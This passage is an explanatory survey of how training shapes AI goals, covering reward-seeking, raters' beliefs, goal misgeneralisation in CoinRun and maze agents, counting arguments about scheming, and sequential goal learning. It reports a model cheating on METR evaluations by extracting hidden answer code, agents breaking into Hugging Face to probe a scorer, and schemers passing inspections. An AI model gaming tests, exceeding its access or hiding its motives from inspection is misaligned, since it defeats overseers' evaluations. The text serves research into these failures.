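When several motivations score equally well, the result depends on inductive bias, including how simple each goal is and how many different goals would work. Speed might also matter, since a habit takes less computation than reasoning from a distant aim. Mallen and Shlegeris compare the process to Bayesian inference, with reward as the evidence and the learning method's biases as the prior. A motivation that scores below the maximum can still emerge if the biases favor it strongly enough. They also acknowledge that their model would be of little use if each update depended heavily on earlier ones.

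### Why the intended motivation scores lower

In the coding example, the intended motivation loses one point because of a faulty test and another because the reward model rewards overconfidence. Developers could fix both faults if they knew about them, but Marklund and colleagues note that reward functions are rarely perfect. Each remaining fault gives an advantage to some motivation that exploits it.

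Under the policy-gradient rule, how quickly a two-point advantage changes an agent's behaviour depends on how often the agent games the task at first. Suppose a single parameter determines how often it does so, the step size is again 0.1, and gaming earns 13 points rather than the 11 earned otherwise. If the agent starts by gaming 1% of its attempts, the average update brings it to 50% after about 540 attempts. If it starts at 0.01%, getting to 50% takes about 50,000. A large network won't follow these figures, but they show why an agent can fail to learn a rare exploit that would earn it more reward. Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models probably finish training without learning some kinds of exploit because they never tried them.

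Developers can try to close the gap by improving the reward, for example by correcting tests or by checking the model with evaluations that training never uses. They can also change the instructions, as in inoculation prompting, where they tell the model during training that it may exploit the tests. A model that games the faulty test is then following its instructions, so a model motivated to follow instructions can earn 12 points instead of 11. To earn all 13, it would also need permission to sound overconfident. How such a model behaves later, under ordinary instructions, depends on how its training generalises.

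Testing before release adds another stage of selection. If developers discard models that fail honest tests, a simple reward-seeker is no longer the most likely to be selected. This favors models with the intended motivation, but also schemers and deployment-seekers that behave well under inspection. Training against the warning signs could make matters worse, because a reward-seeker might learn only to distrust honest tests. That would remove the evidence of its motivation without changing the motivation itself.

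Flawed rewards can also change a system's beliefs instead of its goals. Suppose an agent tries to do what its developers want but keeps losing points for refusing to hard-code the answer a faulty test expects. Training might teach it that the developers want the answer hard-coded. It would then game the task out of obedience. It would stop if someone convinced it that the developers didn't want this, whereas a reward-seeker would stop only if stopping earned more reward.

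### Honesty and what the rater will believe

Skade argues in *What Values May an AI Learn?* that his imaginary chatbot's critic would come to prefer replies the user will believe over honest ones. His argument has no numbers, but a small invented example shows how it works.

A person rates 100 answers, approving the ones she believes and rejecting the rest. She is wrong about five of them.

| Number of answers | True? | Rater believes it? | Rating |
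|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Yes | Yes | Approve |
| 35 | No | No | Reject |
| 3 | No | Yes | Approve |
| 2 | Yes | No | Reject |

Suppose a rater scores 100 answers by whether they believe them, and their beliefs are correct for 95. A critic that scores answers by their truth predicts 95 of the ratings correctly, while one that scores them by what the rater will believe predicts all 100.

Now suppose the critic combines the two features, giving an answer *t* points if it is true and *b* points if the rater will believe it. Training reduces the squared difference between this score and the rating, which is 1 for approval and 0 for rejection. The critic starts out scoring only truth, with *t* = 1 and *b* = 0, so it makes no errors on the 95 answers where truth and belief agree. On the three convincing falsehoods, it predicts 0 but the rating is 1, so training raises *b*. On the two truths that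 the rater rejects, it predicts 1 but the rating is 0, so training lowers *t*. Only *t* = 0 and *b* = 1 predict every rating, and further training moves the critic towards those weights.

More careful rating slows this shift but doesn't change its end point. If the rater made one such mistake in 100 instead of five, the shift would take roughly five times as long, so training might well end before it was complete. Only mistakes that the system can predict cause the shift. If the five wrong ratings were slips of the mouse, unrelated to what she believed, both features would predict 95 ratings correctly, and training would not move the critic away from honesty.

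One response is to use AI systems to help people judge answers, which is called scalable oversight. Skade doubts this will be enough, because a more capable system may learn a very detailed model of its raters and what wins their approval. *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes to model what raters believe and use that model to interpret their feedback. If a rater approved a program because she thought it had passed its tests, her approval is evidence that she values passing tests, even if the program failed them. The paper also characterises cases in which the feedback remains ambiguous.

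Skade also suggests stopping the critic's training after it has learned good values but before it learns to value reward directly. In the example, that would mean stopping while *t* was still close to 1. The developers would need more than the ratings to identify that point, because the critic is still improving by that measure. A language model, unlike his chatbot's critic, might begin with a strong tendency towards honesty, and limited training on slightly flawed ratings might not remove it.

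### When reward-seeking would emerge

*Physics of RL* (2026) presents a mathematical model of when training on many tasks would favour reward-seeking. It defines a reward-seeker more loosely than Turner does, as a system that habitually reasons about how to get reward, whether it wants the reward for its own sake or for some further purpose. A schemer could therefore count as a reward-seeker.

The model divides attempts at a task into those that involve such reasoning and those that don't. If *p* is the share that do, the expected reward is

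*pS* + (1 − *p*)*L*

where *S* is the average reward for attempts that involve reward-seeking and *L* is the average for the others. *L* stands for "local skill", meaning know-how for one kind of task that may not carry over to others. Training increases *p* when *S* is greater than *L*, just as it made the robot take the fast route more often. Practice also improves *S* and *L*, and each improves faster the more attempts use it.

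Reward-seeking therefore has to become common before local skill catches up. If *S* = 0.8, *L* = 0.4 and *p* = 0.001, the push towards more reward-seeking is, in suitable units, *p*(1 − *p*)(*S* − *L*), or about 0.0004, while the push towards better local skill is (1 − *p*)*L*(1 − *L*), or about 0.24. Local skill improves so much faster that *L* can reach *S* while reward-seeking is still rare, and thinking about reward then brings no advantage.

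More varied training can favour the habit of thinking about reward over local skills. Suppose the habit carries over completely from one task to another and local skills don't carry over at all. With 1,000 kinds of task, the initial push towards the habit is 1,000 times greater, or about 0.4, while each local skill still gets 0.24. By this rough calculation, a habit that starts out ten times rarer needs about ten times as many kinds of task. Similarly, in the simulations in *Physics of RL*, the number of kinds of task at which reward-seeking takes over rises as its starting share falls, roughly along a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The pattern persists when tasks differ in difficulty and similarity, provided that reward-seeking helps on average and carries over at least as well as local skill.

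Those are substantial assumptions. The model also assumes that getting better at a task without thinking about reward doesn't help on attempts that do involve thinking about reward. That is unrealistic for programming, where an agent that has worked out what the grader rewards must still write the code. *Physics of RL* notes that dropping this assumption would make reward-seeking easier to reach. But varied training would also favour other general habits, such as doing arithmetic well or checking one's work, which might bring the same gains without any thought of reward.

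Nobody has yet tested the scaling prediction on language models. *Physics of RL* proposes fine-tuning small models so that thinking about reward gives them a known advantage, then training them on growing sets of tasks. It also cites a real training run in which reward-seeking reasoning emerged without anyone intending it. This shows that such reasoning can emerge, but not that the variety of tasks caused it.

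### Cheating by current models

In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published its attempt to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*). The result depended mainly on how the testers treated cheating.

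METR counts it as cheating when a model scores better by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave an estimated time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval: 5 to 40 hours). Counting cheating as success raised the estimate to over 270 hours, and excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours (interval: 13 to 11,400 hours). METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

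The gap shows how much can depend on a scoring rule. A training process that rewarded every apparent success would have rewarded many attempts that METR marked as failures. But METR tested a finished model, so its results don't show which behaviour OpenAI's training rewarded.

The cheating shows that the model could find ways to score without solving the task as intended, and that it often used them. It might have done so because it wanted reward, had a narrow habit of making tests pass, or needed a good score for some longer-term purpose. It might also have misunderstood what the testers would accept, although this is less plausible where the task plainly forbade the method. METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of instructions can affect how often models cheat. Its evaluation focused on what the model could do, and wasn't designed to establish why it cheated.

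A model's written reasoning doesn't settle whether it values reward. A model that writes "I should do this to get a higher reward" may want reward, but it may also be talking loosely about doing well, imitating how AI systems talk in the training text, or seeking reward as a means to some other goal. Better evidence would come from choices in which the possible motives would lead to different actions, such as a choice between finishing the task and getting the reward.

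The same difficulty applies to the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for METR, found that the agents seemed mainly to want to learn how their evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal answer keys. That interest is consistent with both a reward-seeker and an agent that only wants to pass the current test.

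METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR would worry more if later models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Mallen and Shlegeris's account of selection by developers supports the same concern, since a fall in observed cheating could mean either that the intended motivation had gained influence or that a motivation better at passing inspections had.

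Training records might help tell these apart. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to examine whether particular reinforcement learning runs strengthened the misbehaviour, and whether a developer's planned remedies would address the cause.

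## Why the same training data fit several goals

Even if a firm corrected every faulty test and mistaken rating, so that the reward matched its intentions throughout training, it still wouldn't know which goal its system had learned. Training scores behaviour only in the situations it includes, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour in all of them.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an assistant that learns to book flights from a customer's past choices. It scores each flight with weights for its cost, each stop and flying at night, and looks for weights that would have led to the same choices. The customer, Alice, dislikes all three, with weights of −1, −5 and −3. The assistant happens to settle on +1, −5 and +2, as though she liked paying more and flying at night.

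| List | Flight | Alice's score | Assistant's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past | Non-stop, night, cost 7 (chosen) | −10 | 9 |
| Past | One stop, night, cost 4 | −12 | 1 |
| Past | One stop, day, cost 8 | −13 | 3 |
| New | Non-stop, day, cost 4 | −4 | 4 |
| New | Non-stop, night, cost 9 | −12 | 11 |

Both sets of weights rank the same flight first in the past list, so Alice's choice fits both. If an airline then offered the two flights in the new list, Alice would want the cheap daytime one and the assistant would book the other. This would happen even though Alice made no mistake and the assistant fitted her choice perfectly, because she had never chosen between two non-stop flights.

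Reward has the same limitation. When two features always occur together in training, no reward can distinguish an agent that pursues one from an agent that pursues the other. This was true of scanned and intact parcels while the warehouse robot carried only books.

### Keeping the skill but not the goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first demonstrations of this problem in trained agents. It defines goal misgeneralisation as a failure in which an agent that learned to maximise a reward *R* earns little of it in a new environment, because the agent still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward *R*′. In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent no longer does anything sensible.

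One way to make "appears to optimise" precise is to compare two explanations of the agent's path τ. If the path came from an agent pursuing some goal, its probability is p_agt(τ), averaged over possible goals. If it came from a "device", a fixed policy without a goal, its probability is p_dev(τ). Goal misgeneralisation requires low reward and, on average, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ). In a small grid world, a policy that walked to where its target used to be had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. A policy that had memorised one route, and wandered at random when it started elsewhere, had a probability of about 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

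Shah and colleagues add that the system must be able to do the intended task in the new setting, for example after a little fine-tuning. Both definitions concern the described goal from the first section's table, and neither requires the system to contain an evaluator that represents the wrong goal.

Distinguishing goal misgeneralisation from failures of capability matters because the usual remedies for poor performance can make goal misgeneralisation worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a planner with a learned world model and a systematically biased evaluator. Improving the world model would reduce the planner's failures of capability but also help it pursue the wrong goal more competently.

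### The CoinRun experiment

CoinRun is a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level, avoiding enemies and obstacles, to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a few of them. The agent starts at the left and earns points only by reaching the coin, which is worth 10.

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where a coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained this way scored almost the same when the coin was invisible, which suggests that it collected coins only when it happened to run into them.

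The reward in this experiment was correct, since the agent earned points if and only if it got the coin. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the example to distinguish goal misgeneralisation from goal misspecification, in which the training objective fails to capture what people want, though a system can have both problems.

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2% of the training levels made the agents much more likely to go for the coin in the test, and increasing that percentage helped further. In Shah and colleagues' version, agents that trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere in the level.

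A little variety in the training data doesn't always rule out an unintended goal. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a piece of cheese in the upper right corner. When they instead placed the cheese at random within a region around that corner during training, the agents still used the corner as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large. Heading for the corner probably still worked well in the smaller regions because it brought the agent close to the cheese.

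*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that an agent with the wrong goal can still be approximately optimal by the usual standard, average reward, if situations that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal are rare enough. For example, if the coin is away from the end in one level out of 1,000 and an agent always misses it there, the agent loses only 0.01 of a possible 10 points on average. Training may stop before correcting the error.

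The paper's remedy is to minimise the agent's worst expected regret, the gap between the best reward available and the reward it gets. Missing the coin loses the agent 10 points in the worst level, however rare that level is, so there is strong training pressure to correct it. The method can only help with situations that training can produce.

The CoinRun agents also show why inspecting an evaluator may not be enough. Like the Dreamer agents, each had a critic and an actor. Langosco and colleagues showed the critic 950 images from different stages of the game. The critic's score rose near the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. They then let the agent pass through the end wall. The critic gave its highest scores to positions just in front of the wall, but the actor kept running right and went through it all 114 times it got there. The critic had learned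 to value the wall and the actor had learned to move right, so a developer who inferred the agent's goal from its critic would have mispredicted its behaviour.

### An agent that followed a bad guide

Langosco and colleagues designed their environments to produce goal misgeneralisation, but Shah and colleagues also report a case that arose unintentionally. An agent in a simulated 3D world had to visit coloured spheres in an order it had to discover. It gained points for visiting the correct next sphere and lost points for a wrong one. For part of its training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it.

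The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed the anti-expert too, losing more and more points, and did far worse than an agent that moved at random. Its input included its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to notice the problem and try another order.

The reward was correct throughout. The agent earned points for visiting the spheres in the right order and nothing for following the bot, but every bot in training knew that order, so following one also meant visiting the correct spheres. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place, which is a failure of capability. The agent lost more points by competently following a bot that didn't know the order than it would have lost by getting stuck.

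In another of their experiments, the training data separated the two goals, but too weakly to matter. An agent collected apples for points and could pick up shields for protection against monsters. It trained on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always around, so shields were worth having. In episodes of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields instead of apples. Agents that trained on episodes of 100 steps, and so encountered periods without monsters, didn't do this.

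Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to show the failure, so the examples are weak evidence of how common it is.

### What breaks the tie

When the training data fit several goals, chance and inductive bias determine which one a system learns. Chance includes the random values that a network's parameters have before training. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) roughly defines inductive bias as whatever, apart from the observed data, makes a learning process more likely to reach one solution than another.

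For example, suppose a very small evaluator scores the end of a CoinRun level as *w*₁*c* + *w*₂*e*, where *c* is the strength of the "coin" signal in its input and *e* is the strength of the "end of the level" signal. Both weights start at zero, and training reduces the squared difference between the score and the reward of 10.

If *c* and *e* are both 1 in every training level, each step changes the two weights equally, and both end up at 5. If the end of the level is more conspicuous, so that *e* is 2, each step changes *w*₂ twice as much as *w*₁, and training stops at *w*₁ = 2 and *w*₂ = 4. The coin then contributes 2 points to the score and the end of the level contributes 8. The reward is the same in both cases, but in the second the evaluator relies mostly on the end of the level because that feature is easier to pick up.

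Langosco and colleagues found a bias of this kind in an agent trained to reach a yellow line in a maze. In the test, the agent had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. Pursuing either the colour or the shape would have fit the training data equally well, but the agent chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had generalised by colour rather than shape.

They also expect agents to learn proxies that give more frequent feedback than the intended goal. In one of their games, an agent earned reward only by opening chests, which required keys. There were twice as many chests as keys in training. When keys became plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. The order of training can also matter. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) investigates this with agents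 that learn to pursue two objects in turn.

### Simplicity and speed

Some researchers try to predict which goals inductive bias will favour in much more capable systems. Carlsmith examines this question for schemers, such as the paperclip-maker in the previous section. He estimates a probability of about 25% that a model trained with standard methods on varied real-world tasks would be a schemer, if it is goal-directed, understands its own situation, and is somewhat better than humans.

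One argument is that training favors simple goals, because a goal that takes fewer parameters to store leaves more parameters for earning reward. Almost any long-term goal could motivate scheming, so training could produce a schemer with a very simple goal, whereas the intended goal may be complicated.

Carlsmith thinks this advantage is real but tiny. A capable system needs concepts such as honesty in its world model anyway, so its evaluator only has to point to the right one. Suppose the world model contains 2⁵⁰ concepts. A 50-bit label can pick out any of them, so pointing to an average concept takes at most about 50 bits more than pointing to the simplest. At one parameter per bit, those extra bits would use one twenty-billionth of the parameters in a trillion-parameter model.

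The argument from speed counts against schemers. A schemer has to work out that good performance serves its long-term aim and keep checking whether the time has come to act on that aim. Carlsmith supposes that a model can perform 10,000 sequential steps of computation per input and that the schemer's extra reasoning takes ten of them, or 0.1%. By a deliberately cautious estimate, a simpler goal would save at most 0.0001% of the parameters. He concludes that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning probably outweighs the benefit of the simpler goal.

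These are toy figures, as he says, and nobody knows how to convert a percentage of computation into a percentage of parameters. The argument also assumes that thinking time is scarce, which is less true of a model that can write pages of reasoning before it answers.

### Counting possible goals

Another argument also relies on the fact that many different goals could lead a system to scheme. A system needs a fairly specific goal to do well in training without scheming, so there are more ways to be a schemer. Without further information, we should therefore expect training to produce a schemer.

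Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and doubts it, because the more numerous kind of option isn't always the more likely choice. If there are ten Chinese restaurants in Bob's area for every Mexican one, he may still eat Mexican food because he prefers it. Training could also overcome a very large difference in numbers. Suppose there were 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every other goal. If each training step could halve the set of remaining goals, 100 steps would be enough to offset that ratio, and large models may train for more than a million. Carlsmith relies instead on a "hazy" version, which treats the many routes to scheming as a reason to take the possibility seriously but doesn't specify how probable it is.

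Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject both versions. They point out that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn arithmetic. There are 100 million pairs of numbers below 10,000, and one network learned to add such pairs from only 992 examples. An enormous number of functions fit those examples, and nearly all of them give wrong answers on other pairs, yet the network could add pairs it had never seen.

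A network can also fit its training data in ways that generalise badly. Researchers who looked for such solutions found networks that were nearly perfect on the training data but no better than chance on new data, often with parameters close to those of good networks. Ordinary training still produced a network with 98.5% accuracy on new data. The number of bad solutions is therefore a poor guide to which solution gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of parameters, will reach. Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming arising by itself is perhaps 0.1%.

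Evan Hubinger and others replied in the discussion of the essay that one should count parameter settings rather than functions. Simple functions leave more of the network free to vary, so more settings produce them. Suppose a network has 100 bits of parameters. If one function needs 30 of them, the other 70 can take any value, and 2⁷⁰ settings produce that function. If another needs 40 bits, only 2⁶⁰ settings produce it, about a thousandth as many. By this count, the settings that produce a simple rule such as addition can outnumber those that produce all the complicated alternatives, so networks should generalise.

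This reply makes the counting argument defensible, but we can conclude little from the number of wrong goals without knowing how simple each one is. Suppose the network needs 30 bits to encode the intended goal, which competes with 1,000 wrong ones. If each wrong goal needs 40 bits, the odds are about even. If each needs 50, the odds favor the intended goal by about 1,000 to 1, and if each needs 30, they favor the wrong goals by the same margin.

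When the coin was placed randomly in 2% of CoinRun's training levels, the agents mostly learned to go for the coin, although countless strange goals would also have fitted the data. This seems to support the more hopeful view, but those agents couldn't scheme. A capable schemer would behave well in training whatever its final goal, so more varied levels wouldn't rule out that goal as they ruled out "run to the right". How far this result applies to advanced systems depends on whether they come to reason like a schemer.

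Belrose and Pope also doubt that a network has a definite goal to count. They think it learns many habits that apply in different contexts, and that a "goal" is a convenient summary of the resulting behaviour. This describes the CoinRun agents quite well, since their actors and critics were inconsistent with each other. It is less convincing for a system like AlphaZero, whose search uses a separate evaluator at every move.

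*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) states the general form of the argument: if there are many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. The disagreement is largely about whether inductive bias provides such a reason. Counting can show that the training data are consistent with wrong goals, but experiments are needed to find out which goals a particular kind of system is biased toward.

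### Values and surface features in language models

Language models can generalise in unintended ways from examples in a prompt, without any change to their parameters. Shah and colleagues gave DeepMind's Gopher model ten sample dialogues about evaluating expressions such as *j* + *o* − 6, each with exactly two unknowns. In every sample, the computer asked for the missing values and then answered. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" before giving the answer. The rules "ask for what you need" and "always ask something first" fitted the ten samples equally well.

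*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of ambiguity systematically. Each prompt described a series of choices by one user, in which a value always came with the same surface feature. For example, the user might repeatedly choose a legal tool that avoids harming people and adapts to its user over one that corrects past errors and always works the same way. The last question swapped the surface features, so that the tool that avoided harm now always worked the same way and the tool that corrected past errors adapted to its user. The model had to predict which one the user would choose.

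The benchmark has 12,000 such questions, each preceded by 5, 20 or 40 of the user's earlier choices. Nine models from the GPT, Gemini and Llama families predicted that the user would follow the value in 30% of questions on average, with a range of 23% to 40%, where chance is 50%. Larger models did slightly worse overall than smaller ones.

Showing the models more choices made almost no difference. That isn't surprising, because the value and the surface feature went together in every example, so the fortieth example was as ambiguous as the first. Asking the models to reason in writing lowered the average to 0.25, and their reasoning often mentioned the surface features. Telling them to follow the deeper value raised the average only to 0.33.

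The models' difficulty seems to be working out which value explains the choices. When Ashkinaze and colleagues told people which value a user held, 91% of the people's predictions matched it, and language models were also highly accurate when told the values. Neither result shows how well people would do on the main test, in which the models had to infer the value themselves.

A low rate of value-based predictions doesn't necessarily mean the models made errors, since the examples fit both predictions. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting the value-based choice isn't always reasonable, because people don't always choose according to their values. They also deliberately tested a worst case by making the pairing perfect. In everyday data, a user would sometimes choose the harmless tool even when it didn't adapt, and those choices would help to separate the two explanations. The test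 measures a bias in how these models, all from 2024 and 2025, interpret ambiguous examples.

Ashkinaze and colleagues don't measure what the models themselves value. A model that expects a user to choose the adaptive tool is predicting the user's choice, and it might still refuse to cause harm when choosing its own actions. Testing whether a model adopts the value or the surface feature would require training it on the paired choices and then observing what it does when the value and the feature favor different options. The researchers leave this kind of task-specific training to future work.

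## How successive stages of training combine

The CoinRun agents trained on one goal from start to finish, but developers train most current systems in stages. A language model typically learns to predict text, then to imitate example answers, and then to earn reward. Each stage starts from the parameters the previous one produced, so the same final stage can give two systems different goals if their earlier training differed.

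In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Jason Ross Brown and Edward James Young asked whether knowing only which goals an agent had trained on, and in what order, was enough to predict what it would pursue in new situations.

### Agents with one or two goals

Each agent moved through randomly generated mazes of eight by eight squares. Each maze contained one goal object, such as a red cross. Reaching it earned 1 point and ended the episode, and every other step cost 0.1 points. The 12 possible objects combined three colours (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring).

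Brown and Young trained 12 agents for 3 million steps, each on one object. They then copied each agent eight times and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on a different red or black object. Their main analysis used the 12 original agents and the 96 retrained copies, 108 in all. For a later part of the study, they added agents whose mazes also contained a distractor, an object that gave no reward, bringing the total to 298.

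In the tests, each maze contained two objects, and Brown and Young recorded which one the agent reached first. There were 24 test objects, including some with a new colour or one of two new shapes, and each agent played 100 episodes with each of the 276 possible pairs. Most of these choices had no right answer. For example, training on red crosses gives an agent no reason to prefer either a blue cross or a red ring.

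The agents' choices were still consistent. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score, like a chess rating, so that the difference between two scores predicts how often the agent will pick one object over the other. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and tested them on the rest. For 89.73% of the held-out pairs, excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often. The scores would have done much worse if the agents had often preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Each agent therefore behaved roughly as though it had a single ranking of objects, although choices alone can't establish that its network contains an evaluator that stores one.

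### What the agents kept from the first stage

Shape usually counted for more than colour. The agent that trained on a red cross, for example, strongly preferred crosses to red objects. There were exceptions, such as the agent that trained on a red diamond, which preferred red objects to diamonds. Langosco and colleagues' maze agent, which chose a yellow gem over a red line, also favoured colour. The preference seems to depend on how easily a network picks up the particular features it sees, not on a general rule about shapes and colours. In Brown and Young's mazes, crosses had the most influence and black had the least, perhaps because the walls were black too.

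Values from the first stage persisted through the second. One agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross of another colour. It learned to value crosses but still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. To check that this was general, Brown and Young compared agents whose histories differed only in one feature of the first goal. Agents valued a feature much more if it had appeared in their first goal, even though it played no part in the second.

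The results differed when the two goals shared a feature. After training on a red diamond and then on a red cross, an agent valued red more than before, but it valued crosses far less than an agent trained only on red crosses did. The existing value for red inhibited the formation of a new value for crosses.

The agents' scores during training suggest why. Performance often dropped when the goal changed and then recovered quickly, but some agents' performance didn't drop, because the new goal contained a feature they already pursued. An agent that heads for anything red will reach most red crosses even if it ignores shape, so training has little left to correct. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals blocking. An animal that has learned that a tone predicts food will learn little about a light that later accompanies the tone, because the tone already predicts the food.

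Blocking makes the order of training important. When two goals shared a feature, swapping the stages could considerably change what the agent ended up valuing. For instance, the agent often valued crosses much less if it was trained on them second. Brown and Young found no strong effect of order when the goals had nothing in common.

### A model of accumulating values

Brown and Young explain these results with a small mathematical model. It gives an object the value

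*V* = φ · *Sw*

Here φ lists the object's features, with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for each one it lacks. The numbers in *w* summarise what the agent has learned so far and change during training. The matrix *S*, which is the same for every agent, represents how salient each feature is, meaning how readily the network learns about it. An agent choosing between two objects whose values differ by *d* picks the more valuable one with probability 1/(1 + e^−*d*).

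During a training stage without distractors, *w* moves in the direction *S*ᵀφ, where φ now describes the goal object, until the goal's value reaches a target of 1/τ. The constant τ represents how much randomness remains in the behaviour of a trained agent. If the stage lasts long enough to reach the target, its total effect is

*w*_new = *w*_old + [(1/τ − *V*_old)/‖*S*ᵀφ‖²] *S*ᵀφ

The important term is 1/τ − *V*_old, the gap between the target and the goal's value when the stage began. If earlier training has made the goal valuable, the gap is small and the agent learns little.

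Suppose, with invented numbers, that red has a saliency of 1 and crosses and rings each have a saliency of 2. The target value is 5, and *w* starts at zero. For a red cross, the direction *S*ᵀφ is (1, 2, 0), in the order red, cross, ring. Its squared length is 1 + 4 = 5 and the gap is also 5, so *w* becomes (1, 2, 0). Multiplying by the saliencies again gives a value of 1 for red and 4 for crosses.

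The agent then trains on a red ring. It already values a red ring at 1 because it values red, so the gap is only 4. The direction is (1, 0, 2), which again has a squared length of 5. Training adds four fifths of that direction to *w*, which becomes (1.8, 2, 1.6).

| Training | Red | Cross | Ring | Value of a red cross | Value of a red ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
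| Red ring only | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 1.8 | 4 | 3.2 | 5.8 | 5 |
| Red ring, then red cross | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4 | 5 | 5.8 |

After both stages, the agent still prefers the red cross to the red ring, and picks it in about 69% of choices between them. The most recent training rewarded only red rings, and it raised the value of a red ring to the target. But it also raised the value of red, which made the red cross worth more than before. The value of the ring shape reached only 3.2, compared with the 4 it would have reached if the agent had trained on red rings alone.

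These numbers make the effect look larger than it probably was in the experiment. Brown and Young fitted the model to their agents and got a τ of about 0.7, which gives a target of about 1.4 instead of 5. With that target and the same saliencies, the agent would pick the red cross about 56% of the time.

The cross keeps its value of 4 because the second set of mazes contains no crosses, so training on them never penalises the agent for valuing crosses. CoinRun's ordinary levels likewise never penalised running to the right. The model predicts a different result if the second set includes red crosses as distractors. Each time the agent went to the cross instead of the ring, training would lower the value of the cross's features and raise the value of the ring's. Both objects are red, so the two changes to the value of red would nearly cancel out, and the agent would mainly learn to value rings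 more and crosses less. In this model, an old goal survives because later training never puts it in competition with the new one.

Alternating between the goals would also remove the preference. If training kept switching between red crosses and red rings, the model's values would settle at about 1.7 for red and 3.3 for each shape, making both objects worth 5. This follows from the formula, but the experiments didn't test it, since no agent was trained in more than two stages.

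The real matrix *S* is more complicated than the one in the example, because training on one feature can change the value of another. In the fitted version, training on diamonds raises the value of circles somewhat, and training on crosses lowers the value of rings.

### How much the order explains

To test the model, Brown and Young compared its predictions with those of simpler versions. They measured error as the KL divergence between predicted and observed outcome frequencies, which is 0 for a perfect prediction. In one test, they fitted each version to all 298 agents. In a harder test, they fitted each version only to agents with one stage of training, then used it to predict the choices of agents with two.

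| Version | Error, fitted to all agents | Error on two-stage agents, fitted to one-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Treats every outcome as equally likely | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The predictions are much worse when they ignore the first stage, so an agent's earlier goals clearly matter. Ignoring the order in which the agent learned its goals makes almost no difference in the first test. This may be partly because order matters only when the goals differ but share a feature, as they did for just 40 of the 96 two-stage agents in the main analysis. The full model has a clearer advantage in the harder test, where it has to predict how stages combine without having been fitted to any examples. Brown and Young accept that their formula may not fully capture the effects of order.

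The model also assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, which is only roughly true. When Brown and Young fitted feature values directly to each agent's choices, the best any additive model could do, the error was still 0.125. Giving every object its own score reduced it to 0.092. An additive model also couldn't represent an agent that liked red crosses and blue rings but disliked red rings and blue crosses. Many human goals depend on combinations of features too. For example, lateness may hardly matter when delivering books but matter a great deal when delivering medicine.

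All the agents used the same kind of image-processing network and the same learning algorithm, PPO, a common policy-gradient method. Brown and Young trained each agent only once, so chance could explain an odd result in a single agent, but it is unlikely to explain patterns across dozens of them. Every agent also started from random parameters, whereas a language model has already learned from an enormous amount of text before it is trained with rewards.

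### Text about AI in a language model's early training

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether the text about AI in a language model's earliest training data has lasting effects on the model. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the text about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text. Another was trained on the same text plus invented articles, stories and lectures, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions and behaved well. For another model, the added documents showed AI systems behaving badly.

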